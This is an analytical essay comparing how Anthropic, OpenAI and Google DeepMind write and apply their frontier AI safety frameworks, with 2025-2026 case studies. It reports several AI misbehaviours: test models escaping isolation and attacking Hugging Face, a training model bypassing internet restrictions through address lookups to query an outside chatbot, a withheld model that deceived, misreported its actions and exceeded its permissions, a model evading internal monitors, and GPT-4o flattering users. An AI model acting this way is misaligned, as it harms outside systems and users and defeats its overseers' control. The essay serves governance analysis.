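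Anthropic was unsure in both cases. With Opus 4 it treated the doubt as a reason to strengthen its safeguards, but with Opus 4.6 it accepted a subjective assessment as enough to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Both decisions may have been right, but a "cannot rule out" standard still requires someone to decide how much evidence is enough to rule something out.

Such a trigger becomes more predictable if the company also states how sure it must be about whether the threshold has been met. Suppose Anthropic had promised to treat its acceleration threshold as met unless the whole 95 percent interval lay below 2. Given METR's interval, everyone would have agreed in October that the threshold was met.

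Such a promise would in effect lower the threshold. The top of METR's interval is about one and a half times the central estimate, so with similar uncertainty a company would have to act at an estimate of about 1.4. In Anthropic's example, this is roughly a 20-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. A company with poorer measurements would have to act even sooner. That gives companies a good reason to improve their tests, but also a reason to exaggerate the precision of those tests.

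The harm done by an early trigger depends on what follows it. If ASL-3 protections prove unnecessary, Anthropic has done extra security work and Claude has refused to answer some harmless biology questions. Risking an unnecessary halt to training would bring back the worry about Anthropic's old policy, that the consequences of crossing a threshold gave the company a reason not to declare that it had. Doubt is therefore a more dependable trigger for safeguards that a company can tolerate imposing by mistake than for a halt.

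## Who decides, and how much the text leaves to them

When test results are ambiguous, someone has to decide what the company will do. Most safety frameworks assign this decision to a person or a committee and leave them some discretion in making it. To predict the decision, a reader has to know who will make it and how far the text limits them.

### From the testers to the board

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft the Risk Report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks outside experts it trusts for comments. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release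 models. They then send their decision and the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

Ordinarily, the board and the Trust learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. They have to approve the Risk Report only if an argument about marginal risk plays a "major role" in going ahead. Suppose a report concludes that a model could help attackers, but that rivals already sell models that help them just as much. If Anthropic would otherwise hold the model back, the comparison with rivals presumably plays a major role, and the board and the Trust must approve the report. If Anthropic presents the comparison as a minor point beside good safeguards, they don't have to. The two executives approve the report's reasoning, so they have a good deal of influence over whether the board and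 the Trust need to approve it too.

The officer's duties also include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This is a considerable power because a new interpretation can have the same effect as an amendment. To amend the policy, Anthropic needs its board's approval, in consultation with the Trust, and has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It doesn't commit to either step for interpretations. When readers disagreed about what had to double in the research threshold, Anthropic amended the policy, but the officer could apparently have settled the question with an unpublished judgement call.

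OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can give good advice, but it isn't much of a check on the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The group advises leadership on the testers' findings, and leadership can reject that advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so it could remove a persistent objector by not reappointing them, and it picks the chair, who settles any question the group has to decide. OpenAI tells the group to aim for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

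The stronger check is the board, which may reverse leadership's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's power to halt releases when they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in the trial of Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman that the committee had "formally requested" a delay twice. Kolter added that its requests for more information had held up models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

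This is good evidence that someone other than the chief executive can slow a release at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about the framework. Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed and why, so an outsider can't tell whether the committee was enforcing a written requirement or felt uneasy. The committee may also struggle to find problems that nobody reports to it. According to Not For Private Gain, it consists of part-time board members, there is no public sign that it has its own staff, and everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the board of the company the nonprofit oversees.

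OpenAI reassigned the work at the bottom of its chain in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams took responsibility for separate risks, so the dispute is largely over whether to call that disbanding. The Financial Times also reported that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had recently left, according to *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

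OpenAI could reorganise the team without amending the Preparedness Framework, because the framework assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and to leadership and hardly mentions the people who produce the evidence. The change could still affect decisions, because a team that assesses every risk is well placed to notice if the company demands stronger evidence about biology than about hacking. When separate teams do the work, Jain and the advisory group have to make that comparison.

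OpenAI's later wording about its advisory group is also looser. The Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers, but in November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations on whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has reduced the group's role, because the November statement also covers earlier stages of research, where the framework seldom required a review.

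Google DeepMind has published the least about who decides. Its February 2025 framework required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the response when a model reached a warning level, and named three internal councils as examples. A reader couldn't tell which council would act, or what would happen if the councils disagreed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Google DeepMind's text 11 percent for governance, compared with 35 percent for OpenAI's and 49 percent for Anthropic's.

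| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses | In-house specialists, who draft the Risk Report | Staff who run the tests; the Safety Advisory Group | No named group |
| Recommends | No formal adviser; staff and some outsiders comment | Safety Advisory Group | No named group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | "Appropriate" internal bodies, such as three named councils |
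| Can veto | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board; since the 2025 restructuring, also its Safety and Security Committee | No separate veto |
| Is only informed | Board and Trust in all other cases | Employees who ask for a summary | Governments, in some cases of serious unreduced risk |

The companies also differ in who can change the text. Anthropic's two decision-makers propose amendments, but the board has to approve them. At OpenAI, the advisory group comments on proposed changes and leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore both decide on a release and revise the criteria for it.

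### What the wording leaves open

Vague terms are the most familiar source of discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, forbids deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but sets no figure for what is acceptable. Google DeepMind's critical levels concern a "heightened risk of severe harm", and Stelling and colleagues found that the company defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticized OpenAI's sections on safeguards for mostly omitting how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. Two people could therefore accept the same description of the safeguards and still disagree about whether they are sufficient.

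An optional clause rules out nothing, not even the extreme cases that a vague term would exclude. OpenAI writes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, so it would comply even if it never asked one. It commits more firmly in the Preparedness Framework to having third parties evaluate a model, but only if it deems that the model warrants deeper testing and only "when available and feasible". Some companies use optional wording for their most drastic step. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in response to a risk that is "material and unjustifiable". If xAI left such a system running, a critic could complain but couldn't accuse it of breaking its framework.

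The power to interpret a framework matters most when it is used to decide whether the framework applies at all. OpenAI's framework covers new frontier models and some updates, including those with unexpectedly large gains in ability. If it's unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. If the group decided that a model wasn't covered, the required tests wouldn't apply, so there might be little evidence later to show that the decision was wrong.

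Companies also choose which evidence to rely on. OpenAI bases its determinations on the "totality of available evidence". According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it used expert assessments as well as test results to reach its preliminary finding on Astra. The wider evidence led to more caution in this case, but the same freedom would allow a company to discount a worrying score because a few experts found the test unconvincing.

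Anthropic once limited its staff's choice of tests by having its board approve them in advance. It dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often. That is a fair reason, since a board that meets occasionally would have delayed improvements. But the change also lets staff choose the tests after they have some idea of what the model can do.

Each of these choices makes the company's reasoning harder to predict. Suppose an informed reader has an 80 percent chance of correctly predicting each of four judgements: whether the framework covers a model, which evidence the company will credit, whether it will find the threshold reached, and whether it will call the safeguards sufficient. If the judgements are independent, the reader will get all four right only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Predicting whether the company will release the model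 is easier, because different judgements can lead to the same outcome. But a reader who predicts a release for the wrong reasons won't be much better at predicting the next one.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some clauses tie a company's duties to the conduct of its competitors. The clearest example is OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has been less careful, provided that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival and overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. Anthropic included a similar clause in its May 2025 policy, reasoning that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues).

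A hypothetical example shows why the argument has some force. Suppose 100 criminal groups want help from a model. A careless company's safeguards stop 90 of them, while a careful company with an equally capable model stops 99. The careful company then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 91, still more than its rival stops. If the nine groups that get through were all among the 10 that had already beaten the rival's safeguards, the number of groups with access to a dangerous model hasn't changed, and the careful company has done no additional harm.

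The result changes if the two companies' safeguards have different weaknesses. The nine groups might all be ones that the rival had stopped, which would raise the number of groups with access from 10 to 19. Whether OpenAI meets its condition about overall risk therefore depends on how far the same people can get around both sets of safeguards. OpenAI could test its own safeguards thoroughly, but it would have much less information about a competitor's. Its leadership would have to estimate the overlap while a rival was already selling a comparable product.

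Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. In the example, the careless company might now point to the careful one and argue that its own safeguards are nearly as good, so another small reduction would hardly matter. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the weaker company would slow this process, but wouldn't stop it if both companies kept making small reductions. Because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge an adjustment, outsiders could at least see each reduction it made.

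Anthropic currently promises to delay its work under certain conditions that depend on its competitors. One promise applies when Anthropic has a clear lead. Another applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic then promises to match those competitors' protections and to delay its own work until it can. If a competitor adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to copy it, but not necessarily a delay.

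Neither promise to delay applies if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model, because Anthropic then lacks the required lead and its competitors are not all careful. Doubt about competitors also releases Anthropic from the promises, since it needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about them before either one applies. This differs from the case of Claude Opus 4, where doubt about the model led Anthropic to add protection. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its executives.

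Anthropic has more procedure than OpenAI for decisions to go ahead partly because of what rivals do. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, its Risk Report must explain how competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own, how much that comparison counted, and what Anthropic did to press for regulation. If the comparison was decisive, the board and the Trust must also approve the decision. OpenAI's leadership would make such a decision in the same way as any other.

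### Scoring the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much this wording commits companies to. They turned the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria and scored the twelve published frameworks on each from 0 to 100 percent. One criterion, for example, is whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it would accept in each area. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

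The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would average 51 percent, with 47 percent for identifying risks, 28 for analysing them, 54 for treating them and 75 for governance.

Governance offers the most room for improvement. A company with the median score in each part would score about 18 percent overall. If it raised only its governance score, from the median of 20 percent to the best score of 75, its overall score would rise to about 32, close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It would mainly have to set up and write down clear arrangements for who decides, who can object and who audits the result, which doesn't require solving any scientific problem. The median score for having an executive in charge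 of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

The study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pauses in development. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them beforehand. METR had counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50 percent for a binding commitment to halt, and gave eight companies 25 percent or less. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to establish whether it kept its word.

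That conclusion is sound, but the scores give it less independent support than they seem to. The researchers deliberately scored "we may" lower than "we will", so any framework that leaves a lot to judgement was bound to score badly. A supporter of guided judgement could accept every score and still argue that firm promises are premature. The study's benchmark comes from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

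Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the scoring depends on judgement. The paper gives Meta 27 percent for risk analysis in its tables and 30 percent in the text. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy and doesn't reflect the February 2026 rewrite.

The study also scores companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document can score below a careless one with a long document. A company can also earn points for a promise it later breaks. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

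### Discretion in everyday work

Even a framework that scored 100 percent would leave choices to the people who carry it out. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose between courses of action or inaction. He included inaction because it is easy to overlook. A prosecutor who decides not to bring a case rarely has to explain why, and usually nobody can appeal the decision.

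AI companies have similar opportunities to do nothing. If automated tests suggest that a model is nearing the Critical level, OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group decide when to request deeper research. The group would record its reasons internally, but outsiders might never learn that it had considered the question. They are more likely to hear about research the group does request, because OpenAI may publish the results with the model.

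Davis thought some discretion was necessary to do justice in individual cases. He wanted to confine it with clearer rules, structure it by having officials publish their criteria and reasons, and check it by having other people review their decisions. In these terms, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite confined its executives' discretion less but structured it more. It also provides for a check, approval by the board and the Trust, but only for decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk.

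In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described people further down the hierarchy, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals. They cope by developing routines, such as giving most of their attention to the clients who seem most likely to benefit. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy that the public experiences, whatever the official text requires.

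Engineers who test AI models handle far fewer cases than a welfare office, but they also work against deadlines and have to decide how much effort is enough. Somebody has to choose how many times a model may attempt a task, whether an odd result deserves another day's work, and when to alert a manager. The report that then goes to the advisory group and the chief executive already reflects these choices.

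An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates how much can depend on the people who decide. Models that the company was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It isn't publicly known whether the board's committee, which has the power to halt a release, heard about the earlier warnings. If it didn't, that power would have been of little use.

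### The unease of GPT-4o's testers

Decision-makers sometimes give too little weight to the impressions of people below them who notice a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days. The Preparedness Framework didn't govern this problem, since flattery falls far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. But *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May, is unusually open about how the release decision went wrong.

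The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the existing version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify flattery as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

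The user trial was particularly misleading because people often enjoy flattery, so users who preferred the update may have been responding to the fault OpenAI needed to find. A rule requiring good test scores and satisfied users would also have approved the release, which supports the argument for leaving room for judgement. But OpenAI's staff already had that discretion, and they used it to rely on the test scores and the user trial when they could have trusted the testers and delayed the update.

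In response, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try updates early and comment on them. A tester who senses that something is wrong now has an official basis for objecting. But OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object or how serious their concerns must be, so an outsider with the same scores and comments would still have to guess whether the next update would go out.

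## Do the written rules hold when following them is costly?

Several decisions in 2025 and 2026 can show whether Anthropic and OpenAI keep their written commitments under pressure, because each company had made commitments that could delay a model or put it at a disadvantage to a competitor. The flattery in GPT-4o can't show this for OpenAI, because the company's framework didn't cover that behavior.

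A company can amend its framework on Monday and fully comply with the new version when it releases a model on Tuesday. Someone who had read the amended framework would have foreseen the release, but someone who had read it a year earlier might have expected the opposite. Customers, employees and governments plan months ahead, so they have usually relied on the older version. A fair test compares each decision with both the framework in force that day and the earlier version people had relied on.

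### How often the companies rewrite

Anthropic published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. The first version lasted almost thirteen months, while versions 3.1 and 3.2 lasted twenty-seven days each in the spring of 2026.

Counting the changes makes the policy look less stable than it was, because several were small or made it stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. Other changes are hard to classify. Anthropic said version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but it is unclear from that explanation whether the threshold went up or down.

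OpenAI has amended its framework much less often. The second version came sixteen months after the first, and its most disputed change was to stop tracking persuasion. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Fortune (2025) that this was "another example of the technology sector's hubris". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe interpreted the change more neutrally, as a decision to handle persuasion through usage restrictions or leave it to regulators.

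But a stable document is not much help if the rules a company actually works by are set out elsewhere. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI announced new requirements for security, monitoring and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) in a series of blog posts, while its Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that the Preparedness Framework is intended partly "to reflect OpenAI's evolving practices". A document that follows practice is a good record of what a company has been doing, but a weaker guide to what it will do when that practice becomes hard to keep up.

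### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In its first policy, Anthropic defined the safeguards for its second and third AI Safety Levels (ASL-2 and ASL-3) and promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", so that on reaching one level it would already know what the next required. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having fully kept this promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this on the day of the release.

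An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. In March 2025 Anthropic had indeed specified which abilities would call for more than ASL-3 protection, including substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. But the "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to ASL-4, were still missing, and Obsolete noted that Anthropic had also promised to define these before it trained an ASL-3 model.

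Anthropic could also have argued that it hadn't reached ASL-3, because it adopted the protections as a precaution without determining that Opus 4 needed them. That defence would be weak, because the company was operating at ASL-3 and presumably intended, when it made its 2023 promise, to have ASL-4 ready by then.

Anthropic did not breach the text in force in May 2025, because it had dropped the promise seven months earlier. That gap also makes it less likely that it dropped the promise for the sake of this launch. Few people noticed the change, though. It appeared in a redline, a copy of the document with every alteration marked, but Anthropic's main list of versions didn't mention it. Someone who had read the 2023 policy and then checked the list would still have expected a full definition of ASL-4.

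The other change came on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4. A security standard has to specify which attackers it is meant to stop, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," such as a senior engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee who decided to steal the model's weights on their own initiative.

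Anthropic called the change to its security standard a minor revision. Its summary gave no reason and referred readers to the policy's changelog. The narrower standard is defensible, since it is very hard to protect weights from the people who work with them every day, and a company shouldn't claim protection it can't provide. But this was equally true in April, so it doesn't explain the timing. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, it had little need to change the wording that week. If it didn't, Anthropic removed a requirement for more security work days before it would have applied. Outsiders can't tell which without the security assessment. Either way, nobody reading the policy on May 13 could have predicted the standard that Opus 4 had to meet on May 22.

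### Did Anthropic break a promise in February 2026?

The largest amendment to Anthropic's policy was version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The 2023 policy committed the company to pause scaling, or delay release, whenever it could build more capable models than it could safeguard. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to do this unilaterally. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities and then "dialed back that language in February".

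Readers outside the company took the earlier text as a promise to pause, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Teams inside the company worked towards the written safeguards. Competitors also borrowed from the text. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its own framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. None of these people had a contract, but they had reason to expect the company to do what it had written, and some of them acted on that expectation.

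Anthropic answers that the policy was always open to revision. The policy included a procedure for amendments, and Anthropic followed it and published its reasons. The 2025 text also had an escape clause about competitors, so even a careful reader couldn't have been certain that Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic had described this procedure rather differently under criticism the year before. Asked in May 2025 what a commitment was worth if the company could change it, the spokesperson told Obsolete that Anthropic "would disagree" that the policy could be updated at any time, because it had a defined process and was rigorous about its commitments. That answer is compatible with the February rewrite, but the process didn't protect the main commitment, as a reader reassured by the answer would probably have expected it to.

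Suppose a friend says she will drive you to the airport unless something comes up. Her promise is conditional, so she does nothing wrong if she cancels because the road is closed. But you have a fair complaint if she cancels because the drive is long, since she knew how far away the airport was when she offered.

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for no longer promising to pause alone. RAND's finding that nobody could yet protect model weights from the most capable state attackers is closer to a reason the promise was impossible to keep. The prospect that competitors would continue while Anthropic paused is closer to a reason it was difficult to keep. That prospect was foreseeable in 2023, and it is the situation in which a promise to pause alone would matter. A promise that lapses whenever competitors don't join in is a promise to pause together, which is a respectable thing to offer,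 but Anthropic should have described it that way from the start.

Anthropic did withdraw a commitment on which people had reasonably relied, as critics charge, but it did not break its own rules, because it changed them by the procedure they laid down. It could have taken the less drastic option of keeping the commitment and openly using the escape clause when the time came, explaining in each case why it was going ahead. Readers would then have had a general rule and a visible list of exceptions.

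The timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic was escaping an immediate halt. That month it was finding it hard to rule out having reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but reaching it would have obliged Anthropic only to write an argument much like the sabotage report it had just published.

The amendment mattered more in November, when Anthropic found that its threshold for dramatically accelerated research had been met. The 2025 policy had treated dramatic acceleration as a separate level that required safeguards beyond ASL-3, though its definition was not identical to the later one. A reader of that policy would have expected Anthropic, after such a finding, either to add much stronger protection before going further or to openly invoke the escape clause, but the amended policy required neither.

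In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. This is a weak commitment, because a company with no safety framework has the same freedom.

### How OpenAI's Critical threshold worked in practice

OpenAI kept the clause that stops development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, it had to decide whether to apply that clause. A softer provision requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, whether or not it plans to release them.

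On August 7, when it couldn't yet rule out the Critical level for Astra, OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework. That is roughly right, since the softer provision called for extra protection, but OpenAI chose which protections to use.

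For two weeks, OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the general slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to other OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face in July. In a later post, OpenAI linked the two-week pause specifically to the breach and said it used the time to strengthen its training systems. The framework does not require a pause after a security incident, so someone who knew only the framework would not have foreseen this one.

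OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28, while it set new security requirements for it. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that however long it takes to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". This works like a halt clause, but OpenAI wrote the requirements during the pause rather than beforehand.

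OpenAI wrote that these restraints brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covered. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The error is awkward for OpenAI because its framework depends on such estimates.

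On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In an assessment directed by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. Most informed readers would have reached the same conclusion from these results.

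They would have found its effect harder to predict. By then OpenAI had written its new safeguards and restarted the large run, so the halt clause had little left to stop. OpenAI didn't mention the clause in its announcement, and an outsider can't tell whether the company thought the clause had been satisfied or had never applied. Such a rule rightly gives a company a reason to prepare early, but it also lets the company reduce the consequences of a determination by making it late. OpenAI at least published its suspicion more than three weeks before its conclusion.

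Two days after the determination, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The framework allowed this if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the evidence on that was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to in 56 percent of cases and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning and that, when instructed to, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. Careful readers could have disagreed about whether these results justified release. Someone who assumed that OpenAI always releases its models would have predicted the decision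 correctly, but not because of anything in the framework.

### A rewrite announced at the threshold

While this was happening, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in it. OpenAI said it needed an approach broader than the current framework, covering training as well as release.

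A company that rewrites a rule as soon as a model reaches it may never have been bound by the rule. Anthropic's history makes this concern reasonable. There is more evidence against this concern in OpenAI's case. OpenAI announced the rewrite in advance, and the measures it had taken by then were mostly stricter than the existing text. It had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

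OpenAI missed that expectation when it designated Astra as Critical and released it under the old text. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still list tests for the High and Critical levels. OpenAI therefore made the first decision at the highest level without the better rules the drafters had wanted for it. The announcement also did not settle whether the halt clause would survive.

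Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models would be needed if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

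OpenAI, which had a halt clause, paused, while the company that had removed its clause carried on, but the clause may not explain the difference. OpenAI had also just let its models break into another company's systems, which gave it a strong reason to pause whatever its framework required. The comparison would be better evidence if both companies' models had caused similar breaches.

### The pause of September 20 to October 1

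On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. It was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, and its searches of a stored copy of the web were failing. The training system could still look up internet addresses, and the model used these lookups to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France returned the right answer, it sent 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

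OpenAI stopped that training run and then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed a gap in the network controls, and OpenAI decided to stop everything until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It didn't base this decision on a capability threshold. Training resumed on October 1, after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

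A safety case can make this kind of decision easier to foresee because it states the assumptions the company is relying on. If one of them fails, so does the argument for going ahead, and a reader would expect the company to stop the run. The wider suspension took more judgement, because OpenAI could have argued that other runs were safe on the grounds that their models had not found the gap. Outsiders could not have predicted either decision, since they learned of the assumptions only when OpenAI explained why it had stopped. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI was still describing full safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star".

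The same episode tested a much more specific rule, with a worse result. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff would receive an urgent alert if the monitoring system found a likely violation of a critical security boundary. They were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours after one of them had acknowledged it. The run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have. If this was an urgent alert, staff exceeded the month-old limit by about two hours.

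OpenAI therefore seems to have missed the 30-minute limit on the day, then gone well beyond anything its framework required by suspending work on all of its best models. Meeting the limit would have been easier, since it meant interrupting only one run. The limit was still useful because outsiders can measure the delay against it instead of arguing about whether the staff responded promptly.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

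On September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint notes that the September incident was a separate problem involving a different model.

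Nobody at OpenAI named a threshold in the framework that GPT-6.1 had reached or a rule that it had failed. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, citing CNBC, quotes Jain as describing "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models that go to users, but no public document states how high that bar is.

The framework could have supported the same decision. For dangerous models, it calls for safeguards against both malicious users and a misaligned model. It suggests several claims a developer might make, including that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception". That claim would have been harder to defend for GPT-6.1, but OpenAI could have relied on monitoring or restricted permissions instead.

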